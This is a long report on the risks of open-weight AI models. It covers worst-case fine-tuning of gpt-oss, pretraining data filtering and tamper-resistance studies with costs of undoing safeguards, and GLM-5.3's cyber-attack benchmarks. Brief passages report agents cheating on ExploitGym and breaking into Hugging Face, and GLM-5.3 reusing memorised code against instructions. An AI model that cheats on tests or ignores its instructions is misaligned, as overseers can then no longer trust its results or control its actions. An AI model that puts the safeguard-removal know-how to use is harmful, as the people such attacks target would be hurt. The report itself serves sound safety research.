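They compared these copies with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed o3. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent the most an attacker could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in both fields. The company was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology, so the threshold was not far above o3.

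### What the altered model could do

| Test | Human score | Altered gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Above the experts |
| Obscure practical knowledge in biology | 63% (a strong PhD-level expert), 80% (experts' consensus answers) | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median expert) | Below the median expert |
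| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (a strong PhD-level expert) | Below the expert |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Not measured | 3 percentage points below o3 |
| Five simulated network attacks | Not measured, though OpenAI expected a professional to solve all five | 0% without help |

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point in practical knowledge and trailed it on the rest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average the altered model scored about the same as o3, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

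The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals didn't help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early. No model in the comparison, including o3, completed a simulated network attack without help.

A real attacker can keep trying, so Wallace and colleagues also estimated how the share of professional puzzles solved would grow with the number of attempts, k:

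share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α accounts for how repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way. The attempts are independent if α is 1, and each extra attempt helps less if α is lower. By this estimate, it would take 367 attempts to reach 75%. That many failures would probably expose an attacker on a live network, but someone searching downloaded code for flaws can fail in private as often as they like.

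### Whether the test reached the ceiling

The test was demanding in one respect, because few attackers have training methods as good as OpenAI's. The researchers tried several other ways to improve the hacking results, but none added more than four percentage points.

But nobody can prove that a better method does not exist. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was limited and that they gave the model only basic tools. Most of their tests were also harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks. The results show what the best methods of mid-2025 could get out of the model, but the weights will still be available when training methods have improved, so an attacker in 2027 may be able to get more.

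OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker also excluded some plausible attackers. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods and gave the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model and publishes its version. The company might mean no harm, but other people could build on its work. OpenAI had not asked METR to consider anyone with more resources than the imagined attacker.

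The biology verdict depended heavily on laboratory troubleshooting. METR noted that o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, the test of errors in published procedures. One outside recommendation was to stop using ProtocolQA for the threshold because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap, and added the test with unpublished procedures. All the models fell short on that test too, which makes the verdict more convincing. It is still uncertain how much a model's weakness at troubleshooting would hold back a novice who can ask it unlimited questions.

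METR also asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not reveal them. Outsiders can therefore see how the model scored against experts, but not which scores would have stopped the release.

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. The review was narrow, because METR could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the model. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval for its public account. METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, but said its conclusions had not changed.

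Other outside experts were mostly approving. According to thezvi, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the chance that gpt-oss-120b would look High in hindsight at about 25%, but thought the release made the world safer on balance. That is a large chance of error for a decision OpenAI can't reverse, although it is one person's estimate. David Manheim said OpenAI seemed to have acted as responsibly as possible, which he called "a very low bar". Steven Adler praised OpenAI for testing altered copies and for explaining which recommendations it rejected, but complained that it had dropped an earlier promise to test all its frontier models as rigorously.

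### When every developer adds only a little

OpenAI's second finding, that gpt-oss added little to what other open models offered, is a claim about marginal risk. The researchers altered only gpt-oss, and most of the rival models had no web access, so the rivals' scores probably understated their worst-case abilities. The comparison was therefore cautious in one way, because it would exaggerate how much gpt-oss added.

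The comparison did not account for the cost of running each model. The larger gpt-oss fits on a single high-end graphics processor, while thezvi noted that Kimi K2 has a trillion weights, more than eight times as many. If two models get the same score, more people can misuse the one that is much cheaper to run. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they had considered only test scores, and that ease of use might also matter.

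SecureBio compared the altered gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, then the strongest open model available, and found that gpt-oss was generally better. But before OpenAI published its model, two other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI ran more comparisons and found that both were competitive with the altered gpt-oss, so the expected effect of releasing gpt-oss was smaller.

The next developer can include gpt-oss in its own baseline, so small increases in risk can still add up. thezvi warned about this, and Wallace and colleagues recommended for the same reason that developers also consider the absolute risk. An absolute limit such as the High threshold stops the buildup, but only for developers that have one and test against it.

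*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that in mid-2025 developers had no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights. Meta had recently published its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. The paper observed that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If the second company judges its own models against existing open ones, that release becomes part of its baseline. OpenAI could reasonably defend gpt-oss as adding little to what other open models offered, since it had also stayed below an absolute limit. The comparison with other open models would be a poor rule by itself.

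### When a model crosses the threshold

OpenAI's tests did not place gpt-oss at the High level, so the company did not have to decide what to do with an open model rated High. It can still release a closed model at that level behind safeguards it can enforce, as it did with ChatGPT agent. It can't do that with an open model, so the method mostly supports keeping such a model on the developer's servers until someone finds a safeguard that survives retraining, or until society can cope better with the misuse.

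Wallace and colleagues expected this problem. They wrote that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and they called for better tamper resistance and more investment in defences against biological and cyber threats. In hacking, the safety margin disappeared quickly. In August 2025, every model failed all five simulations, most of which were easy. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a whole corporate network. The two sets of simulations are different, but a developer could no longer reassure the public by reporting that its model scored zero.

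OpenAI's two tests can also conflict. Suppose a rival has already published a model that would count as High. A second model of the same strength might add little risk, so it could pass the marginal test but still fail the absolute one. A developer that held back would lose users and prevent little harm while the rival's model was available. But if every developer published in this situation, the threshold would stop applying as soon as the least careful company crossed it. The developer would do better to keep to the threshold, at least until it has checked that its model is no cheaper, easier to alter or more reliable than the rival's.

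### Rules for other developers

The most detailed attempt to turn worst-case testing into a general rule came from China in November 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of Z.ai and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, cites the gpt-oss study and calls worst-case testing of altered models a necessary step before an open release. It also recommends audits with full access to the weights, and new tests whenever a developer materially changes a model's training, tools or form of release.

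Its central principle is that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh four things together:

- **Deployment environment:** where and how people will use the model.
- **Threat source:** who might misuse it, from ordinary users to teams with resources like the developer's own.
- **Enabling capability:** the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights by altering them.
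- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand and recover from the harm.

A model crosses the threshold when the danger from the first three exceeds what society can absorb. Skilled attackers count for more than their numbers suggest, because one team can remove the safeguards and publish a copy that anyone can use. The developer then puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
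|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for maliciously altered copies | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and the sites that host the model take extra measures | Release in stages, or limit access to vetted researchers or approved uses |
| Red | Crosses a red line, for example in cyberattacks or biological threats | Suspend or postpone the release and reassess |

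These rules improve on the gpt-oss study by specifying in advance what should follow a bad result. Read literally, the red rule applies even if a rival has already published something equally dangerous. To address the ratchet, Tse and colleagues also advise developers to review periodically whether many small increases in risk have added up to a large one. They cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, which Z.ai gave to vetted security partners before publishing the weights.

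However, the framework has no numerical cut-offs and leaves the threshold to the developer's overall judgement. Two companies could test the same model and put it in different zones, and a company under commercial pressure has a motive to choose green. Societal resilience is especially hard to apply. Tse and colleagues say the same model could be acceptable for one society and not for another, but published weights reach every country at once, so a cautious developer would have to plan for the least prepared country.

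The framework also recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. This saves small developers needless work, but the frontier keeps advancing. By late 2026, an open model with the hacking skills that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April would be behind the best closed models but just as dangerous. Developers should therefore use the gap to the frontier to help estimate marginal risk, but not to decide whether to run the worst-case test.

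Support for managing these risks extends beyond one framework. Tse and colleagues cite the United Nations' scientific panel on AI and the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities. Both call for urgent action on open-weight risks that preserves the benefits of openness. This agreement does not oblige any company to run the test or publish the result.

A developer whose model fails the test needs tamper-resistant safeguards, and Tse and colleagues regard filtering dangerous material out of the training data as one of the most durable. OpenAI had filtered the data for gpt-oss and also cut several biology datasets by about half. Yet gpt-oss performed about as well on biology tests as the closed o4-mini, which was trained without that cut. Halving the biology data evidently does not halve what a model learns, so a filter would have to be more thorough or better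 targeted to make much difference.

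## The Deep Ignorance experiment: safeguards built into the weights

A language model picks up most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Refusal training comes later and is much shorter. It changes whether the model uses its knowledge but leaves that knowledge in place, so a little fine-tuning can reverse it.

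Unlearning is an attempt to go deeper. The developer takes a finished model and trains it to do badly on a chosen subject, for example by scrambling the internal signals that the subject produces. This also wears off quickly. Casper and colleagues reported that when outside teams attacked the best methods, the safeguards held for several hundred fine-tuning steps at most. (A step is one small adjustment to the weights after processing a batch of text.)

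In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the research group EleutherAI and UK AISI, tested the alternative of removing dangerous material from the training data before pretraining. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject instead of uncovering what it already knows. OpenAI's attempt at this with gpt-oss had little visible effect, but O'Brien's team filtered much more thoroughly and published the details.

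### How the filter worked

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design but different filters, and one had no filter at all. The full filter worked in two stages:

1. **Blocklist:** A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to biological threats. Any document with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data. More than 90% of documents passed this way.
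2. **Classifier:** A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, checked the rest and removed those it judged dangerous.

For the first 500 billion tokens, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, about 8.4% of documents. They compared two versions of the filter on the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more specialised material. The blocklist alone removed 9.4% of those documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 5%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

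To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is close to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. Some of the questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for choosing at random. So the researchers made one version without the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and another that never showed the model the options side by side.

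### What the filtered models withstood

On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of material they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best earlier methods. They also still lacked the filtered knowledge after fine-tuning on unrelated text, whereas an unlearning method called circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A business that adapts a model for a harmless purpose could therefore accidentally remove an unlearning safeguard, but would probably not undo the effect of filtering.

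Teaching the models false information about biological threats was much less effective. It seemed to slow relearning slightly but often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the fake documents still familiarised them with the subject.

The models in the experiment were weak by the standards of 2025. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half of the standard WMDP-Bio questions correctly, and they tested factual knowledge, not whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work. The experiment is good evidence that filtering can keep facts out of a model, but weaker evidence about how filtering affects the practical help a model can give.

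### Information supplied in a prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant paper's summary. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. This is a serious limit of filtering, because many models can now search the web or a user's files.

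O'Brien and colleagues point out that if harmful information is easy to find, a person could find it without the model. That is true of a single fact, but a model may help more when someone has to combine many sources. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a large model without knowledge of a subject can search as well as one with it. Human experts search better than novices, so the filter may still help.

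A closed provider could even benefit from this limit by training one model that lacks dangerous knowledge and connecting it to a library of sensitive research only for vetted users. Once the weights are public, anyone can connect the model to such a library.

Circuit breaking made the models worse at using information supplied to them, but no combination of defences in the study withstood every attack. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning were still brittle against kinds of tampering that require fewer resources. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to use filtering as one of several defences.

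### An earlier attempt to protect finished models

Filtering requires a developer to train a new model, so researchers had first tried to make existing models tamper-resistant. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) called a safeguard tamper-resistant if it still worked after a broad range of strong attacks. They assumed the attacker could not afford a significant fraction of the original training cost, since someone with that much money could train a model without safeguards. They also required the model to remain useful, because otherwise a developer could pass the test by replacing the weights with random noise.

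Their method, TAR, rehearsed attacks during training. It took a model that already had an ordinary safeguard, ran short simulated attacks on it, and adjusted the original weights so that the attacks would achieve less. For dangerous knowledge, it repeated this 750 times to minimise:

4 × (the attacked model's confidence on dangerous text) + (damage to ordinary abilities)

The researchers tested TAR on Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, with 28 fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps. These are the scores when the protected subject was biosecurity:

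| Safeguard | Biosecurity score before attack | Average score after attack | General knowledge before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU, an unlearning method | 31.2% | 57.7% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 24.0% | 31.3% | 54.9% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so TAR apparently kept most of the knowledge inaccessible. But it also lowered the model's general knowledge score by 12 points, which few developers would accept in a commercial product. TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

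The worst result is also more informative than the average, because an attacker can try several methods and keep the one that works. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR failed against two of the 28 attacks, though they expected later work to fix this.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, made a broader critique. It used several case studies to show that tests of these defences can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are, and it advised researchers to limit their claims to carefully defined attackers. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison partly because this study and another had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency.

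### What a tamper-resistance figure means

Researchers can measure tamper resistance by fixing the attacker's budget and checking how much of the lost ability returns. They can also fix the goal, such as matching an unfiltered model, and measure how much fine-tuning it takes to reach it. Both results depend on the attack, the test and the unit of measurement.

Steps are a particularly poor unit for comparing safeguards because their size varies between studies. One step covered about 30,000 tokens in Deep Ignorance and about 262,000 in a 2026 study of protein models, described below. A safeguard that survived 5,000 of the larger steps would have withstood about four times as much training data as one that survived 10,000 of the smaller ones.

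*TamperBench* (2026) tries to make comparisons fairer by applying the same suite of attacks to different models and tuning each attack for each model. *TamperTest* tracks a model's behavior throughout fine-tuning, which can distinguish a safeguard that fails immediately from one that fails only near the end.

Neither approach shows by itself whether an attacker could afford the attack. Suppose that undoing a safeguard costs $200. That might deter a curious teenager, but it is no obstacle to a criminal group. An attacker has to pay for three things:

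total cost = computing + suitable training data + expertise

The computing for the attacks on Deep Ignorance was cheap. O'Brien and colleagues reported that their attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost $170 at $5 per processor-hour. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, put the cost of the 10,000 steps at about $200. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) assumed that the 17 hours covered all four attack runs, so one run would cost about $50.

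O'Brien and colleagues conceded that 10,000 steps was not many in absolute terms, but argued that data would be the real obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and material on actual weapons would probably be harder to assemble. This is the best argument that a filter can stop an attacker with little money. The argument is weaker for a group, whose members can share the cost and the retrained model.

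### Whether the results carry over to larger models

Four studies in 2026 examined how filtering and related methods work at different model sizes. Three compared filtered models with unfiltered ones and found that the gap between them in the filtered subject grows with model size. Larger models learn more from specialised text, so they lose more when a developer removes it from the training data.

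Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from language models as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. They filtered individual tokens, so a mostly harmless document could stay in the training data without its medical passages. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was much less effective, lowering performance on medical text only to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

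The token-filtered model could still be trained to refuse medical questions, despite a common worry that a model ignorant of a subject might not recognise questions it should refuse. After refusal training, it refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained with whole medical documents removed did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

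But a filter that leaves a large gap can still be cheap to undo. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at UK AISI, studied protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of human text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. This had little effect on the models' performance on other proteins, but fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost abilities, at a computing cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model. O'Brien's argument about scarce data hardly applies here, since most of the relevant protein data is already public.

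The cost did rise with model size, and between the two largest models it rose roughly in proportion to the number of weights. If that continued up to a trillion weights, the computing would cost about $16,000 to $26,000. This estimate is a very rough extrapolation from small protein models, but it is far below the multimillion-dollar budget OpenAI assumed for an attacker in its gpt-oss tests.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make relearning harder. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them during pretraining in a step that made the model worse at predicting medical text, taken once after every 50 ordinary training steps. Their largest model, with about 1 billion weights, needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone.

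That is a twentyfold improvement, and the advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about the length of 15 to 20 novels. Filtering alone did not become more durable as the models grew, since the smallest model needed slightly more tokens (0.13 million) than the largest.

Glarou and Jaggi's figure of 0.10 million tokens and O'Brien's of 300 million both describe how well filtered models resist fine-tuning, but they differ by a factor of 3,000. The studies used different subjects, models and tests, so neither figure is a general estimate of how much fine-tuning filtering can withstand. Learning to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model does is probably much easier than learning to answer difficult questions about biological threats.

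None of these experiments used a language model with more than 7 billion weights, while the largest open-weight models have a trillion or more. A larger model might piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless text that a smaller one could not use, and might learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses. The trend in the gap is encouraging, but nobody has publicly shown that it continues at the largest sizes, or that the safeguard would be too expensive for an attacker to undo.

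### Removable modules

Filtering also removes knowledge that honest researchers need, and training a second, unfiltered model for them would be very expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a single model with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. Text on each subject always updated that subject's module but only sometimes updated the rest of the model. Removing a module then had about the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data.

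Modules also worked better than ordinary filtering when labels were incomplete. When half of the training data had no labels, the model without its modules was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A model trained on filtered data was as good as an ordinary model 85% of the way through, because the filter missed all the unlabelled material.

A developer could use this method to publish the weights without the dangerous modules and offer the complete model to vetted users on its own servers. The developer would have to protect the withheld modules from theft as carefully as a closed provider protects its weights. Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion weights and gave the attacker only about half a million tokens for fine-tuning. They expected that an attacker with more tokens would recover some of the missing abilities.

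### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues identified 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, which they grouped into five areas:

| Area | What researchers still need to work out |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter across languages, media and model sizes; which data produce which abilities |
| Tamper-resistant training and unlearning | How to make unlearning last; how to change a model's beliefs without side effects; how to stop a model from using harmful information it retrieves |
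| Tampering tests | How to build rigorous benchmarks; which modifications to include in a worst-case test; which attacks and defences to prioritise; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | How to keep part of a model private without attackers reconstructing it; how to make this fast and cheap enough; whether special hardware or encryption could help |
| Tracing models | How to identify a published model, trace its ancestry and verify how its developer trained it |

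Progress in one area often depends on progress in another. For example, a developer can't tell whether a new unlearning method is better without reliable tampering tests. Developers also rarely disclose how much data they filtered or how much computing power the filtering took, so outsiders can't easily explain why one filter worked and another didn't.

### Why cyber skills are harder to filter

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. Hacking doesn't fit well into either group because it depends partly on specific facts, such as how a known exploit works, but mostly on programming and reasoning skills, as Anthropic said of Mythos Preview. A filter thorough enough to remove those skills would also ruin the model as a programming assistant.

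Roland and colleagues included a cybersecurity module, but they trained it on research papers and measured how well the model predicted similar text, so their result does not show that removing the module would stop a model from finding a flaw in real software. They acknowledge that dangerous and useful abilities may be impossible to separate cleanly when they overlap heavily, and Casper and colleagues list offensive and defensive hacking as an unresolved case.

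A developer could still filter malware and detailed accounts of past attacks out of the training data. This might slow down a novice with a weak model, but a capable agent could look up much of the missing information. It could also run its code, see what failed and try again, which is far harder with a pathogen. Filtering would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face's staff relied on GLM-5.2 to explain real attack commands, and a filtered model would have been much less useful to them.

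Filtering is therefore a more promising safeguard for biology than for hacking. The developer of an open-weight model that is good at finding software flaws has to rely more on choosing when to publish it and who gets access first.

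## GLM-5.3: a delayed open release and how its safeguards held up

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026 but held back the weights on safety grounds. It gave selected security partners access in controlled environments while it ran more tests and strengthened the safeguards, then published the weights on August 28.

Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified a delay this way before. He took it as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open weights. He may not have been impartial, since Concordia AI published its risk framework jointly with Z.ai three months later.

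Z.ai wrote in the documentation it released with the weights that the model's cyber skills had developed faster than expected, with the largest gains "further up the exploitation chain", meaning in turning flaws into working attacks (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but had not set out to improve its attacks this much.

All of the improvement came from further training. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June, but Z.ai trained it on longer and more varied tasks. This more than doubled the model's score on a test of building cyberattacks, whereas gpt-oss gained almost nothing when OpenAI retrained it to be better at hacking in 2025. In principle, an outside group could have done the same as Z.ai with the public GLM-5.2 weights, though few have Z.ai's staff or its supply of training tasks.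 This possibility strengthens the case for testing altered copies of a model before releasing it, as OpenAI did.

### Which safeguards survive a download

Z.ai described three safeguards for GLM-5.3: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. It said they would distinguish attacks from legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching and authorised security testing. Only the refusal training is part of the weights, so people who download the model do not get the other two.

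Z.ai promised to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, but that limit would apply to downloaded copies only if the published weights lacked those functions.

The licence adds little protection. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the very permissive MIT licence. GLM-5.3 has its own licence, which also lets people use, alter, fine-tune and sell the model. According to Cornelißen, it differs from MIT in one clause. A company that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than $10 billion over twelve consecutive months, must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it.

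That clause gives Z.ai some influence over how the largest cloud companies protect the model, but these companies are also the best able to run guardrails without Z.ai's encouragement. Smaller hosts need no review, and a criminal would ignore the clause.

The model's size is a more practical obstacle. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion weights, which take up 1.5 terabytes uncompressed. The most compressed version Cornelißen lists needs 217 gigabytes and performs noticeably worse. A desktop computer costing a little over €10,000 can barely load a moderately compressed version. Cornelißen argues the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggest, since anyone who can afford such hardware could have paid $20 for access to a commercial model.

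But a commercial account comes with guardrails and monitoring, and attackers can rent or steal hardware instead of buying it. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government-backed testing body, has pointed to reports of attackers running open-weight models on cloud systems they had hijacked.

### What two weeks could achieve

Z.ai announced on August 14 that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high severity, Axios reported. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, and others were in widely used VMware and Apache software.

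Two weeks is little time to fix that many flaws. Open-source maintainers patched only 75 of the serious flaws from Project Glasswing in its first six weeks. The delay could have given Z.ai's partners a small head start on fixing their own software, and it gave Z.ai time to work on the model's refusals. Cornelißen notes that outsiders can't judge what this work achieved, although later tests of the safeguards give some indication.

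### What the model can do

Z.ai published scores on three cyber benchmarks. CyberGym measures how well a model finds flaws, and ExploitBench tests how powerful an attack it can build from a flaw it already knows about. ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on when they broke into Hugging Face, counts how many attacks a model completes within a time limit.

| Z.ai's results | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mythos 5 |
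|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | – | 84.5% | 83.6% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 76.5% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in two hours | 29 | – | 105 | – | 181 |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in six hours | 39 | – | 130 | – | 247 |

Most of the headlines were about CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than the best closed models. But GLM-5.2 was already good at finding flaws, so the new model scored only seven points higher than what people could already download. On ExploitBench, it scored 30 points higher than GLM-5.2 and 22 higher than Kimi K3. Most of the risk that the release adds over earlier open models is therefore in building attacks.

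ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones, from reaching and crashing the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The setup resembles the period after a company has published a fix but before all its users have installed it, when a model that can turn a patch into an attack puts those who haven't updated at risk.

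Outside tests support Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities. In its September 17 assessment, CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Anthropic's researchers found the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be due to chance.

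CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench, close to GLM-5.3's 54.4%. Z.ai's own table shows a much wider gap, but with Mythos 5, which came out two months after Mythos Preview. The three sets of results agree fairly well. In August, anyone could download a model about as good at building attacks as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release in April.

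### How a test can miss a dangerous skill

Japan's AI Safety Institute almost reached the opposite conclusion. After testing GLM-5.2, it reported on October 2 that advanced attack-building skills had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. GLM-5.3 had already been public for five weeks, so the institute repeated the test on it. At first, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80.

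The reason, visible in the logs, was that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings that controlled how the model used its reasoning and whether it could see its earlier reasoning, then reran the test. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) that GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34. GLM-5.2 improved only to 3.37.

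The three settings mattered more than the choice of model. A developer that had run only the first test could have believed the weights were nearly harmless and published them. Attackers can change the settings too, and the institute warned that failing to find a skill in one setup does not show that the model lacks it.

In the second run, GLM-5.3 reached the most serious level of attack on eight of the 41 flaws, including arbitrary code execution on seven. Claude Opus 4.8 reached that level once, and GLM-5.2 never did. Opus averaged 5.22 points, but the institute had changed the settings only for the two GLM models, so the comparison may slightly favor them. With the safeguards outside the model switched off, CAISI's figure for Opus 4.8 works out to about 6.1 points, still well below GLM-5.3's score.

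The institute estimated the cost of running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks at $679, or about $85 for each of the eight most serious attacks. That is cheap for work that normally requires a specialist. But the test ran V8 without the sandbox and other protections that surround it in a real browser, so none of these attacks would have taken over someone's computer on its own. The flaws were also public, and the model may have been trained on analyses of them.

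Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, found a similar problem with memory when it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws the firm had planted in open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular had also seen closed models do this. A model that remembers the original code can presumably spot a planted change more easily, so such tests probably overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar software. This is another reason to give little weight to a lead of less than one point on CyberGym.

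In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce memorised code, but the model repeatedly did so. It may ignore other restrictions too, which is a risk for defenders who let it work unsupervised on their own networks.

### Complete attacks

Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios, based on real incidents, in which it had to plan and carry out an attack in several dependent stages. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, the model used its foothold in one application to reach internal services, found alternative routes through the network and coordinated programs on several machines. It also wrote and repaired its own tools for extracting data.

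The best closed models are still much better at this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in another Irregular assessment, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The two sets of scenarios were not identical, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Irregular said GLM-5.3 was following a path that closed models began with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

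### What the Kimi K3 test had suggested

A month before Z.ai's announcement, the evidence about open-weight models was more reassuring. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that it never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20.

Kimi K3 completed the full attack on the simulated corporate network once, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The most capable closed models completed it in six or seven of their ten attempts. The network had around 20 machines but no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it a way in.

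*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cited the zero out of 41 as a sign that people might be more alarmed about open-weight models than the threat justifies. That was a fair conclusion about Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3 was already making it outdated. The Japanese institute got its seven successes with a single try at each flaw.

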